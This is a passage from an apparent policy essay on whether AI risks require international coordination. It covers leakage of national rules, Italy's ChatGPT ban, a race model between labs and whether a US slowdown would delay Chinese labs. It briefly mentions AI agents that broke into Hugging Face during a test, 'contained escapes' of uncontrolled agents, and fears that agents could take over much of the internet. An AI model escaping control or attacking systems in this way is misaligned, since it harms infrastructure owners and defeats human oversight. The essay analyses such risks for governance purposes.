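Children's use of chatbots is less clearly domestic, because the company may be abroad. Bengio and colleagues report that tens of millions of people now use "AI companion" apps, and that a small minority of them show signs of growing lonelier and withdrawing from other people, though this finding covers users in general, not children specifically. The receiving country can still protect children by requiring age checks, banning certain features, or blocking a service that refuses, as Indonesia blocked Grok. Some teenagers will get round a block, and a company may leave a small country rather than adapt its product. Even so, a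 national rule can prevent a good part of the harm while neighbouring countries do nothing.

A data centre's noise and its demands on the local water supply and power grid affect the people who live nearby, and a council can prevent these harms by refusing planning permission. If the company then builds elsewhere, the council has still achieved its aim. If the aim had been to limit the training of frontier models, the same move would count as leakage. Whether relocation defeats a rule therefore depends on which harm the rule is meant to prevent. The data centre's carbon emissions do cross borders, but they belong to climate policy because they have the same effect as emissions from a steelworks.

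### The framework of Dennis and colleagues

A government may want to cooperate with others even on a harm that stays within its borders, for example to share the cost of testing. In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) therefore assess policy areas against a broader set of four factors that give states a reason to cooperate. Their premise is that international cooperation is complex and costly, and that not every AI issue requires it.

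The first two factors are cross-border externalities, which the three questions above are meant to measure, and regulatory arbitrage. Uneven governance capacity is a reason to cooperate because some governments cannot test a model or investigate an accident by themselves, and a country that cannot detect a dangerous incident cannot warn others about it. The Centre for Future Generations, one of the paper's partner institutes, adds in its summary, *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, that such gaps create "systemic vulnerabilities".

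The remaining factor is interoperability, meaning that products and safety measures that meet one country's rules also work under another's. Tech Policy Press' *The need for and pathways to AI regulatory and technical interoperability* gives the example of a health-care algorithm that complies with the EU's strict data rules but could violate the laws of American states that permit broader collection of biometric data, or need a security review before export to China. The American example is weak, since a company doesn't normally break a law by collecting less data than it permits. The Chinese example is more convincing, because a second review takes time and money however good the product is. The article also cites an estimate by APEC, the forum of Pacific economies, that compatible frameworks could increase cross-border AI services by 11% to 44% a year, though this doesn't measure any effect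 on safety.

Dennis and colleagues applied the four factors to nine areas of policy on data, compute and models. They found strong benefits from internationalising five of them:

- oversight of compute providers, the companies that rent out processing power
- content provenance, or ways of showing where a piece of content came from and whether AI made it
- model evaluations
- incident monitoring
- risk management protocols, the procedures by which developers identify and reduce risks

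The factors may explain why these areas did well. A customer who wants to avoid oversight can rent chips in another country, so records kept in only one country will miss that customer. A label on an AI-generated picture is of little use if the foreign website displaying the picture cannot read the label. Many countries use the same few models, so they can share evaluation results that most of them could not have produced themselves. After the Hugging Face break-in, anyone running a similar website had good reason to want the details quickly.

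The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance (records of where training data came from), chip distribution and bias mitigation. The Centre for Future Generations concludes that governments should handle these four nationally or with less international involvement. That seems right for privacy, where countries disagree about what to protect and each can enforce its own law on firms that operate there. The conclusion is more surprising for chips, which few countries make and many import. Perhaps the countries that control the supply are reluctant to share decisions about it. Supporters of proposed treaties that depend on tracking chips would probably rate this area higher.

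Nick Ashton-Hart disputes the view that bias is a national matter. In *Avoiding an AI race that nobody wins*, he argues that a model takes on biases from the language and culture of the people who train it, and that reducing them needs global cooperation at every stage of development. He has a point about models that most countries import. A Kenyan regulator can test an American model for bias against Kenyans and forbid employers to use it in hiring, but only the developer can retrain it. This is a reason to share tests and expertise, but it doesn't show that Kenya's ban would fail unless other countries adopted the same one.

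The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 lists the same four factors as problems that are harder to solve without strong international coordination. Stephen Clare was a lead writer of that report and the second author of the paper, so this is not independent confirmation. Bengio and colleagues also note in the report that coordination limits national sovereignty, leaves less room for countries to experiment with different rules, and can involve long negotiations between governments with different values. They recommend no particular policy and describe the choice of where to coordinate as an ongoing challenge. A high score on the four factors therefore shows that cooperation would bring benefits, but a government still has to weigh them against these drawbacks.

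### Scoring six risks

The table below scores six risks on how much of the harm falls abroad and how hard it is to block. The first score runs from 0, if almost none of the harm falls outside the country where it originates, to 3, if nearly all of it does. The second runs from 0, if the receiving country can easily block the harm, to 3, if it can block very little. The product of the two scores is a rough measure of the need for an international agreement. The scores are judgements and assume that the harm occurs, so a separate column covers the evidence for each risk. The table leaves out published model weights, remote access and competitive pressure because they are ways in which the listed risks spread or grow.

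| Risk | Harm abroad | Difficulty of blocking | Product | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 3 | 3 | 9 | Mostly forecast |
| Agents outside anyone's control | 3 | 2 | 6 | Contained escapes observed, lasting ones forecast |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | 2 | 2 | 4 | Use by attackers observed, net rise in damage partly forecast |
| Failure of a widely shared model | 2 | 1 | 2 | Reliance observed, large failure forecast |
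| Harm to children from chatbots | 2 | 1 | 2 | Some harm observed among users in general |
| Hiring discrimination | 0 | 1 | 0 | Observed |

A risk can be large and still have a low product. Hiring discrimination may affect more people this year than all the other risks in the table, but it scores zero because a national law can deal with it.

A reasonable critic could change several rows. Hiring discrimination scores zero because the table treats the employer as the cause. Ashton-Hart would presumably blame the foreign developer as well, and a 2 for harm abroad would give the risk the same score as children's chatbots. A critic who doubts that banks can protect themselves by switching models, because the models are so similar, would raise the score for shared-model failure from 2 to 4. The right score for cyberattack depends on a country's defences. A country with good defences might rate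 the difficulty of blocking at 1 and a country with poor ones at 3, which gives products of 2 and 6.

Critics could object to the pandemic row on the grounds that vaccines and border controls would work better than the table assumes, which would lower the product to 6. They could also object that practical obstacles will stop nearly all attackers, with or without AI. This second objection is about how likely an attack is, so someone who makes it can accept both scores and still give the risk little weight.

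Critics would disagree most about how to score agents. A critic who sees the Hugging Face break-in as a badly contained test might expect similar incidents to stay small and victims to stop them, and could score both columns at 1, for a product of 1. Another who expects agents that no defender can keep out would score the difficulty of blocking at 3, which makes the product 9.

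## Estimating what a national restriction loses to other countries

Once a government has found a risk that crosses borders, it can estimate how much a restriction of its own would achieve. The basic sum is the earlier formula with a partial cut in place of a complete ban, and it counts activity instead of risk:

fall in world activity = the country's share × its cut × (1 − leakage).

Suppose, for illustration, that one country does 5% of the world's frontier development and another does 70%. Each halves its activity, and 60% of what it cuts reappears abroad. The first country's cut equals 2.5% of the world total, but 1.5 percentage points reappear elsewhere, so the world total falls by 1%. The second country's cut equals 35%, of which 21 points reappear, so the world total falls by 14%.

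The same leakage rate is harder to believe for the large country. The rest of the world has to expand by less than 2% to replace the small country's 1.5%. Replacing the large country's 21% requires countries that did 30% of the work to expand by 70%, and they would need the chips and data centres to do it.

### Why the sum fails for weakest-link risks

This calculation counts every unit of activity as equally dangerous. But a weakest-link risk depends on the least careful lab, and if that lab is abroad, a 14% fall in world activity may not reduce the risk at all.

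Many risks lie somewhere between these two cases. Suppose 100 projects around the world each have the same independent chance of publishing a model that gives real help with making a pathogen in a given year. The large country's restriction leaves 86 of them. If each project's chance is one in 10,000, the chance that at least one publishes such a model falls from 1% to 0.86%, which matches the 14% cut given by the sum. If each project's chance is one in 20, it falls only from 99.4% to 98.8%. The sum therefore works when a disaster is unlikely but overstates the benefit when one is nearly certain. Two people who agree about leakage can still disagree about a national restriction because they disagree about how likely dangerous releases are.

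### Relocation, and what carbon leakage suggests about it

Development can move abroad when a company trains its next model elsewhere or its engineers take foreign jobs. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) compares this to merchants who docked a few miles along the coast to avoid a king's tax. It warns of a race to the bottom but gives no figure for how many developers have moved.

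Most of the evidence on what a national restriction loses to other countries consists of threats and surveys. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a survey in which 43% of British founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. They may have been thinking of American investors as much as of British rules, since the organisation that ran the survey also complained about shortages of capital and talent. The paper also cites a 2023 report that OpenAI might leave the EU if its rules were too strict, but OpenAI stayed. Computing moves more easily than people do, and Chinese labs already rent chips in foreign data centres, a practice that a US rule of November 2026 restricts.

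Economists have better numbers for climate policy. They measure carbon leakage in the same way, as the rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home that caused it.

*Carbon Leakage in a Small Open Economy* (Beck, Kruse-Andersen and Stewart, 2020) models a carbon tax in Denmark and finds leakage of about 70%, against 10% to 30% in typical studies of large coalitions. Much of the Danish leakage came from an EU policy rather than from the country's small size. The EU limits the total emissions of certain industries and lets firms trade permits, so a Danish firm can sell a permit it no longer needs to a Polish one. With international climate policies removed from the model, leakage fell to about 20%. AI development has no such permit system, so the lower figure is the better comparison.

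Other estimates of leakage vary widely. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews 25 modelling studies with estimates from −8% to 90% and an average of 27%. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) uses trade data from 2000 to 2020 for manufacturing in 49 countries. It finds a median of about 3% and an average of 14%, with much higher rates in small open economies and in industries such as basic metals. Chen and colleagues also report that after governments introduced emissions trading, some investment moved away from the schemes in the EU and China, but the evidence on trade in goods is mixed.

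The table applies some of these rates to the two countries in the example.

| Leakage | World total falls by (country with 5%) | World total falls by (country with 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (median in the trade data) | 2.4% | 34% |
| 27% (average of the models) | 1.8% | 26% |
| 60% (the example) | 1% | 14% |
| 90% (highest of the models) | 0.25% | 3.5% |

Even at the highest rate, the large country's restriction does more than the small country's would do with no leakage at all.

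Leakage also depends on who else takes part. In the studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed, covering another 10% of the world's emissions lowered leakage by almost five percentage points. They cite a 2015 model by Paroussos and others in which leakage through lost competitiveness fell from 28% to 3% when China joined the EU's efforts. For AI, this suggests that one agreement between the leader and its closest follower could prevent more leakage than agreements with many countries that build no frontier models.

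Leakage can be negative because a strict policy encourages firms to invent cleaner technology, which other countries then adopt. A safety law could have the same effect if it led developers to invent a cheap way of testing models and foreign labs copied it.

The comparison with carbon has limits. A steel company needs years to build a new plant, but a person can change chatbots in a minute, so restrictions on the use of AI may leak more than a carbon tax. Restrictions on frontier training may leak less, because training needs scarce chips. Carbon also leaks through prices, because when one country burns less oil, the price falls and others burn more. Similarly, if American labs bought fewer chips, other buyers might get them sooner and more cheaply, unless export controls stopped the sale.

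### Switching to foreign models: Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, OpenAI cut off ChatGPT for internet addresses in Italy after the country's data protection authority ruled against the company. It restored the service on 28 April after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. Hardly anyone expected the ban, so researchers could compare Italians with people in similar countries before and after it.

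Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They reported that after Italy blocked ChatGPT, Italian developers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day. People still quote the 50% figure, but Kreitmeir and Raschky have replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which studied over 36,000 users and found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced developers. Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, perhaps because they no longer had to correct ChatGPT's mistakes.

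In a longer study, *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) tracked 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for about four months and found that the ban lowered Italians' productivity by 6.4%. The loss was about 15% among novices, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found for less experienced users. The studies' different lengths may explain part of this contrast, since Kreitmeir and Raschky's later study covers only four working days after the ban, and a beginner might manage well without ChatGPT for a few days but fall behind over a month.

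Bonabi and colleagues also checked whether Italian developers had switched to GitHub Copilot, a paid coding assistant that remained available and supported some programming languages better than others. If many had switched, their output should have held up better in the languages Copilot supported well. It fell by about 5% in those and 8.5% in the others, a difference small enough to be chance. They also tested whether VPNs had distorted their result by looking at the first week alone, when they assumed few people were using VPNs. That test is weak, because searches for VPNs peaked at the start of that week. If many developers did get round the ban, losing ChatGPT reduced output by more than 6.4%.

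The ban also affected people outside programming. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that financial analysts in Italy used less AI during the ban and issued fewer profit forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. An earlier paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), notes that many employers restrict what staff can install on company networks, which may explain why some analysts did not use VPNs to get around the ban. It also found that Italian companies whose work depended more on generative AI lost about 9% of their market value relative to less exposed companies, though the Italian stock market as a whole showed no significant change.

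So a single country's ban did reduce the use of a foreign service, even though anyone could evade it with free or cheap software. But Italians had few other chatbots to switch to. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude were still accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues date Bard's European launch to July 2023 and Claude's to May 2024, both after the ban. Bertomeu and colleagues give the same date for Bard, so that date is probably right. In December 2026, an Italian who lost one chatbot could open several others or download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a ban on a single product would be far less effective.

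What counts as a loss depends on the rule's purpose, as it does when a council turns away a data centre. The Italian authority wanted OpenAI to handle personal data differently, and OpenAI made changes, so programmers who used a VPN in the meantime did not defeat the ban's purpose.

### Governments that loosen their rules

Foreign governments may respond to a strict rule by offering a looser one. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, argue that governments use AI, privacy and intellectual property law to compete with each other, while companies try to play governments against each other and sometimes to capture regulators. A government that lets firms choose which country's rules to follow invites regulatory arbitrage, but one that imposes its own rules on everyone who does business there fragments the world market, so that firms have to satisfy each country separately.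 Lancieri and colleagues expect like-minded countries to form clubs with common rules, but they think differing interests and high stakes will also pull governments towards isolation.

China and the United States have both loosened AI rules, but it is harder to show that either did so to attract business from a stricter country. Abiri gives the example of China, which dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI in 2023, and quotes the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who thinks China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage. President Trump cancelled his predecessor's order on AI safeguards in 2025. Both governments wanted their own companies to grow faster and might have done the same if no other country had regulated AI. Anthropic told the American government in 2025 that authoritarian regimes were courting American AI companies.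 That is closer to competing for foreign business, but Anthropic was asking for help with energy supplies at the time and had a reason to stress the danger.

### Rivals that speed up

Rivals add to leakage only if the restriction makes them build faster, for example because they win the restricted company's customers and spend the added revenue on research.

There is little direct evidence of how much a national restriction loses to other countries. Abiri cites Andreas Schumacher's 2024 study of thirty semiconductor companies, which found that those affected by American export controls later spent more on research and filed more patents. Abiri also argues that chip shortages pushed Chinese AI developers to use computing more efficiently. Both claims concern American restrictions on a rival's supplies. They are weak evidence of what China would do if the United States restricted its own labs,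 since that would leave Chinese labs with less reason to economise on chips and perhaps less reason to hurry.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers a simple model of whether a rival would hurry. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so any increase in safety lowers a team's score by the same amount. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

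A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks.

The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, in which none of them can do better by changing its own safety level alone. The calculation is easiest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives

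*s* = *μ*/(*en*).

The chance of disaster is then 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least as large as *en*. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
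|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In the model, more hostility always raises the danger, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams gamble then, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%.

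Surprisingly, teams in the model are always safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning without taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team always wins, but it can be only as safe as its lead allows. If the gap between the top two teams is Δ and their enmity is *e*, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, so two hostile teams that know they are equally capable take almost no precautions. When skill matters little and enmity is low, teams are safer knowing everyone's capability than only their own.

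This raises a concern about public rankings of AI models, which let every lab see how close its rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues point out, however, that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements.

The model leaves out a lot, including governments. Armstrong and colleagues mention that one could add uncertain information, different levels of enmity between teams, and a race that unfolds over time. The model also has only one winner, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Teams can't copy each other's work, so the model has nothing like distillation or open-weight release, and safety research never makes caution less of a disadvantage.

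The model can easily include a law that binds only one team. Suppose two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1 do not know their own or each other's capability. Without a law, each chooses a safety level of *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Suppose instead that one government forces its team to choose *s* = 1, and the other team knows this. The unregulated team then wins with probability 1 − *s*²/2, so it maximises *s*(1 − *s*²/2) by choosing *s* ≈ 0.82. It wins two races out of three, and the chance of disaster falls to about 12%. The unregulated team is more careful because it needs to take less risk to keep up. The regulated team also gains, because its chance of building a successful AI rises from 25% to 33%.

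This result is fragile, because several unregulated rivals would still race each other, and a rival that doubted the law would have no reason to relax. But it means the usual picture of a race gives no general reason to expect a rival to speed up when one country adds a safety rule.

### From "rules leak" to "do not regulate"

Some politicians see the race with China as a reason for the government to leave AI developers alone. Abiri quotes US Senator Ted Cruz, who wants to beat China by out-innovating it and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

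A serious argument for delaying regulation is that safety rules take time and money, and a company that loses a few months may also lose customers, engineers and investors. These losses can compound, because frontier data centres cost billions and customers who have built one company's model into their software are slow to switch. The country could then lose military security and influence as well. On this view, a government that cares about safety should win the AI race first and regulate afterwards, when it is strong enough to make its rules effective.

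Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it works only if the extra lead lasts, the rules slow developers enough to matter, and being ahead protects the country more than careless development endangers it.

Abiri has the better case on the first of these. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one on a popular ranking shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The American lead of three to nine months in late 2026 supports the same conclusion. If a country drops a rule to gain a month, its rival will probably still reach the same capability within a year.

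The evidence that rules barely slow companies down is weaker. Abiri notes that a British scheme for testing new financial products under supervision cut the time to approval by 40%, and that firms that completed it attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. Those firms may have been better to begin with. Abiri also notes that American drug regulators cut their median review time from 26.6 months to about 10 after a series of reforms. This shows that a regulator can speed up, but not that companies would be slower without one. Abiri accepts that bad rules can be expensive, and cites an estimate that the American banking reforms of 2010 added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs.

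One of Abiri's examples supports the opposing argument. To show that China regulates too, Abiri reports that a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot by about six months, which is as long as the central estimate of the entire American lead. Most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once the paperwork was standard, so the delay depends heavily on how well prepared the regulator is.

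The loss also depends on whether a rule delays releases or slows progress. If testing adds a month before each release but the company trains its next model in the meantime, a six-month lead shrinks to five months and stays at five. If a rule makes all research 10% slower, the leader loses another 1.2 months every year, and a six-month lead is gone in five years. A government worried about the race therefore has good reason to prefer testing to broad limits on research, though this argument only concerns which rules to adopt.

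Dropping the rules also adds risk at home. Abiri argues that this leaves a country with fewer defences against cyberattacks and AI-generated propaganda in the near term, engineered pathogens later, and eventually AI systems that nobody controls. The break-in at Hugging Face is a small example, since the models came from one American company and the victim was another. An untested model can do some of its first harm in the developer's own country, even if that country is ahead of China in AI.

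The race argument hardly applies to the mid-sized country with one AI company, because it has no lead to lose. For a leading country, the dispute is about how much it would benefit from a few months' lead. Abiri concedes that giving up safety rules might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, such as the chance to secure critical infrastructure or make a breakthrough in defence. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development could believe that even three months would be enough, while someone who expects rivals to copy each advance would consider three months too little to justify giving up the rules.

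## Estimating how much time the leading country can gain by slowing alone

The usual argument against acting alone assumes that when one country slows down, the others continue at the same speed. This is a safe assumption for the mid-sized country with one company, because foreign labs were not learning much from that company. It may be wrong for the United States, because if Chinese labs improve partly by copying American models, an American slowdown would leave them less to copy and slow them down too.

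*America First*, an August 2026 essay in the newsletter mtslive, argues that the United States might be able to slow AI progress everywhere by itself, and much sooner than it could negotiate a treaty. It notes that some people claim both that China might overtake the United States if American labs slow down and that Chinese progress comes from copying American models. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a lab that depends on copying can keep up with the leader but may struggle to pass the model it needs to copy. The essay acknowledges that this argument is speculation with little evidence behind it.

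### What Chinese labs take from American models

The argument depends on the dependence share, the fraction of a follower's progress that comes from copying or learning from the leader. Most of the evidence for a high share is accusations of distillation. According to the news site tokenfeed, Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026 of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that by July Anthropic was saying Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. *America First* also lists Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, among those who link Chinese progress to American models.

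If the accusations are true, Chinese labs copied on a large scale. But a count of exchanges does not show how good their models would have been without the copying. Anthropic also competes with these labs for customers, and it made the July claim while asking for tighter export controls on China.

Anthropic itself has put more weight on hardware. In testimony to the US Senate, the company's Tarun Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. China depends on America and its allies for this hardware too, but a Chinese lab's chips run just as fast when American labs slow down, so progress that comes from chips doesn't count towards the dependence share.

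Chinese labs also invent techniques, and American labs copy some of them. *America First* credits Chinese labs with several that are now central to the design of American models. For the share itself, the essay uses a rough estimate by the independent researcher Gavin Leech and warns that he may not be confident in it. It then calls for a proper measurement of how much of each foreign release derives from the public abilities of American models.

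The fairly steady gap between the two countries, about seven months on average, does not show how much the follower depends on copying. A lab would stay a constant distance behind the leader if it copied everything, or if it copied nothing and worked at the same speed. These cases would look different only if the leader slowed down or cut off the copying. Anthropic tried to cut it off in September 2025, when it barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from using its models anywhere in the world, as Chhabra told the Senate. The accusations five months later suggest that the ban did not keep those companies out, so it was a weak test of how they would do without copying.

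### A simple model of the delay

Some algebra shows how much depends on the missing number. The model below is an illustration and not a forecast.

Measure capability in months of progress at the leader's old pace. The leader is *g* months ahead and slows to a fraction *s* of that pace. A share *d* of the follower's progress depends on the leader and slows down with it, while the rest continues as before. The follower's pace is then

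*ds* + (1 − *d*).

Before the slowdown *s* is 1, so both sides make one month of progress per month and the gap stays the same. Afterwards, the gap shrinks each month by the difference between their speeds:

*ds* + (1 − *d*) − *s* = (1 − *d*)(1 − *s*).

The follower therefore draws level after *g*/[(1 − *d*)(1 − *s*)] months. During each of those months the leader falls 1 − *s* months short of where it would have been. Multiplying the two gives the total delay to the world frontier at the moment the follower draws level:

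*g*/(1 − *d*).

The leader's new pace *s* cancels out, so the delay is the same however much the leader slows. With a lead of eight months, the delay is eight months if the follower copies nothing and 20 months if 60% of its progress depends on the leader. In the second case, if the leader halves its pace, the follower draws level after 40 months. The frontier advances by 20 months in that time instead of 40, a delay of 20 months. If the leader stops completely, the follower draws level after 20 months and the frontier has not moved, so the delay is again 20 months.

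The table gives the delay in months for leads within the likely American range of three to nine months.

| Lead | *d* = 0 | *d* = 0.3 | *d* = 0.6 | *d* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 4.3 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 6 months | 6 | 8.6 | 15 | 30 |
| 8 months | 8 | 11.4 | 20 | 40 |
| 9 months | 9 | 12.9 | 22.5 | 45 |

The dependence share matters at least as much as the lead. A leader three months ahead of a follower with *d* = 0.8 can gain more time than a leader nine months ahead of a follower with *d* = 0.3.

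The leader's pace still determines how quickly the delay builds up. If a leader with an eight-month lead works 10% more slowly and *d* is 0.6, the follower needs 200 months to catch up, but the frontier is delayed by only 1.2 months a year. That does little against a danger expected next year. A complete stop adds a month of delay every month but uses up the lead ten times as fast.

So far the follower has not reacted. Suppose it sees its chance and raises its independent effort by a quarter. With *s* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.6, its pace rises from 0.7 to 0.3 + 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.8. It draws level after about 27 months instead of 40, and the delay falls from 20 months to about 13. Measures that cut its independent effort by a quarter would have the opposite effect and raise the delay to 40 months. Once the follower's effort changes, the leader's pace no longer cancels out:

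| Leader's new pace | Follower's effort unchanged | Effort up by a quarter | Effort down by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 20 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| Half | 20 months | 13 months | 40 months |
| 90% | 20 months | 6 months | Never draws level |

A gentle slowdown is therefore a poor choice if it alarms the follower as much as a sharp one would. If the follower hardly notices it, or has too few chips to speed up, a gentle slowdown is safer because the leader can reverse it long before losing its lead.

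### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the follower slows down as soon as the leader does. But a follower that is eight months behind still has eight months of the leader's work to copy. It might keep up its old pace until it had almost caught up, and so draw level with a delay of only eight months. Its dependence on the leader would slow it only afterwards, when it had nobody left to copy.

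The share *d* is also hard to interpret. A Chinese lab that distils Claude may do so to save money or effort. If it could replace most of what it copies with its own research, the relevant *d* would be much lower than the share of its work that it now copies.

What happens after the follower catches up could matter more than the delay. If the follower can manage only 0.4 of the old pace by itself while the leader is still working at 0.5, it can't pull ahead, and the delay keeps growing. If the follower has learned to work without the leader, it may take over the frontier with weaker safeguards. The leader could then return to full speed and copy the follower.

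Parrack (2026), writing for the research group Forethought in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives a reason to expect the leader to win that second race. Parrack puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one, though public data from early 2025 suggested five to one. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Since research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of chips, Parrack estimates that the American lab does research about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally good models. On those figures, the United States could use up its whole lead in models and still regain it if it kept its lead in compute.

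Parrack also thinks a slowdown may set developers back less than it seems to. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these delays. This is plausible for accidents that more testing would have caught, but one company's delays do not show how far a slower pace would have set back all the others.

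The leading country could lose its lead, which Parrack calls "functionally illusory" if China can distil American models, steal their weights or copy the secrets behind them overnight. In the model, theft of the newest weights sets *g* close to zero, so the leader can gain almost no time by slowing. The openness that makes a follower dependent on the leader can therefore also make the lead worthless. Parrack wants to use some of the time gained to protect the labs against spies.

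The model also treats each country's capability as one number, although labs have stronger models than the ones they release. *America First* suggests that American labs could slow their public releases more than their internal development. Chinese labs would have less to copy, and the United States would keep its lead. Slower releases would also delay open-weight copies of dangerous models. They would not prevent accidents that begin inside the labs, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which started in an internal test.

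### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Employees of the American labs began discussing whether to slow down soon after the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the break-in had forced the company to pause training, and that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

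On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated development meant AI systems doing the research that leads to better AI systems. The employees feared this could speed up progress until nobody understood or controlled the results.

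The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, credits the letter's success partly to this, because people could sign without agreeing that it was time to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and both companies endorsed the letter. By one count from that day, the signatories included about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

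The letter's signatories assumed the opposite of *America First*. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and Leo Gao of OpenAI added that nobody was willing to. If *America First* is right about dependence, that pressure is weaker for the United States than the letter suggests. The tools would be useful in either case, because a government that wanted to slow its own labs would also need a way to measure and limit their pace.

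Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, thought the letter was too mild. He objected to its statement that society "may need" to buy time, and argued that if engineers disagreed as much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately.

### Amodei's plan

On 12 September, Amodei went further than the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies had to start slowing down, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that the models that attacked Hugging Face might have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of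 billions of dollars in damage.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
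3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. This argument sets a limit on the second step. In the model above, the limit is exactly right if *d* is zero, but too strict if Chinese labs depend on American ones, as Anthropic's own complaints about distillation imply.

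Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. With a six-month lead, the model gives 12 months if *d* is a half and 24 if it is three quarters. If *d* is lower, the United States would need a longer lead to gain that much time. To lengthen the lead, Amodei asked Washington to restrict chips and crack down on distillation. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his belief that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Anthropic had earlier described a future in which such measures produced a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would provide the extra year or two even if Chinese labs copied nothing.

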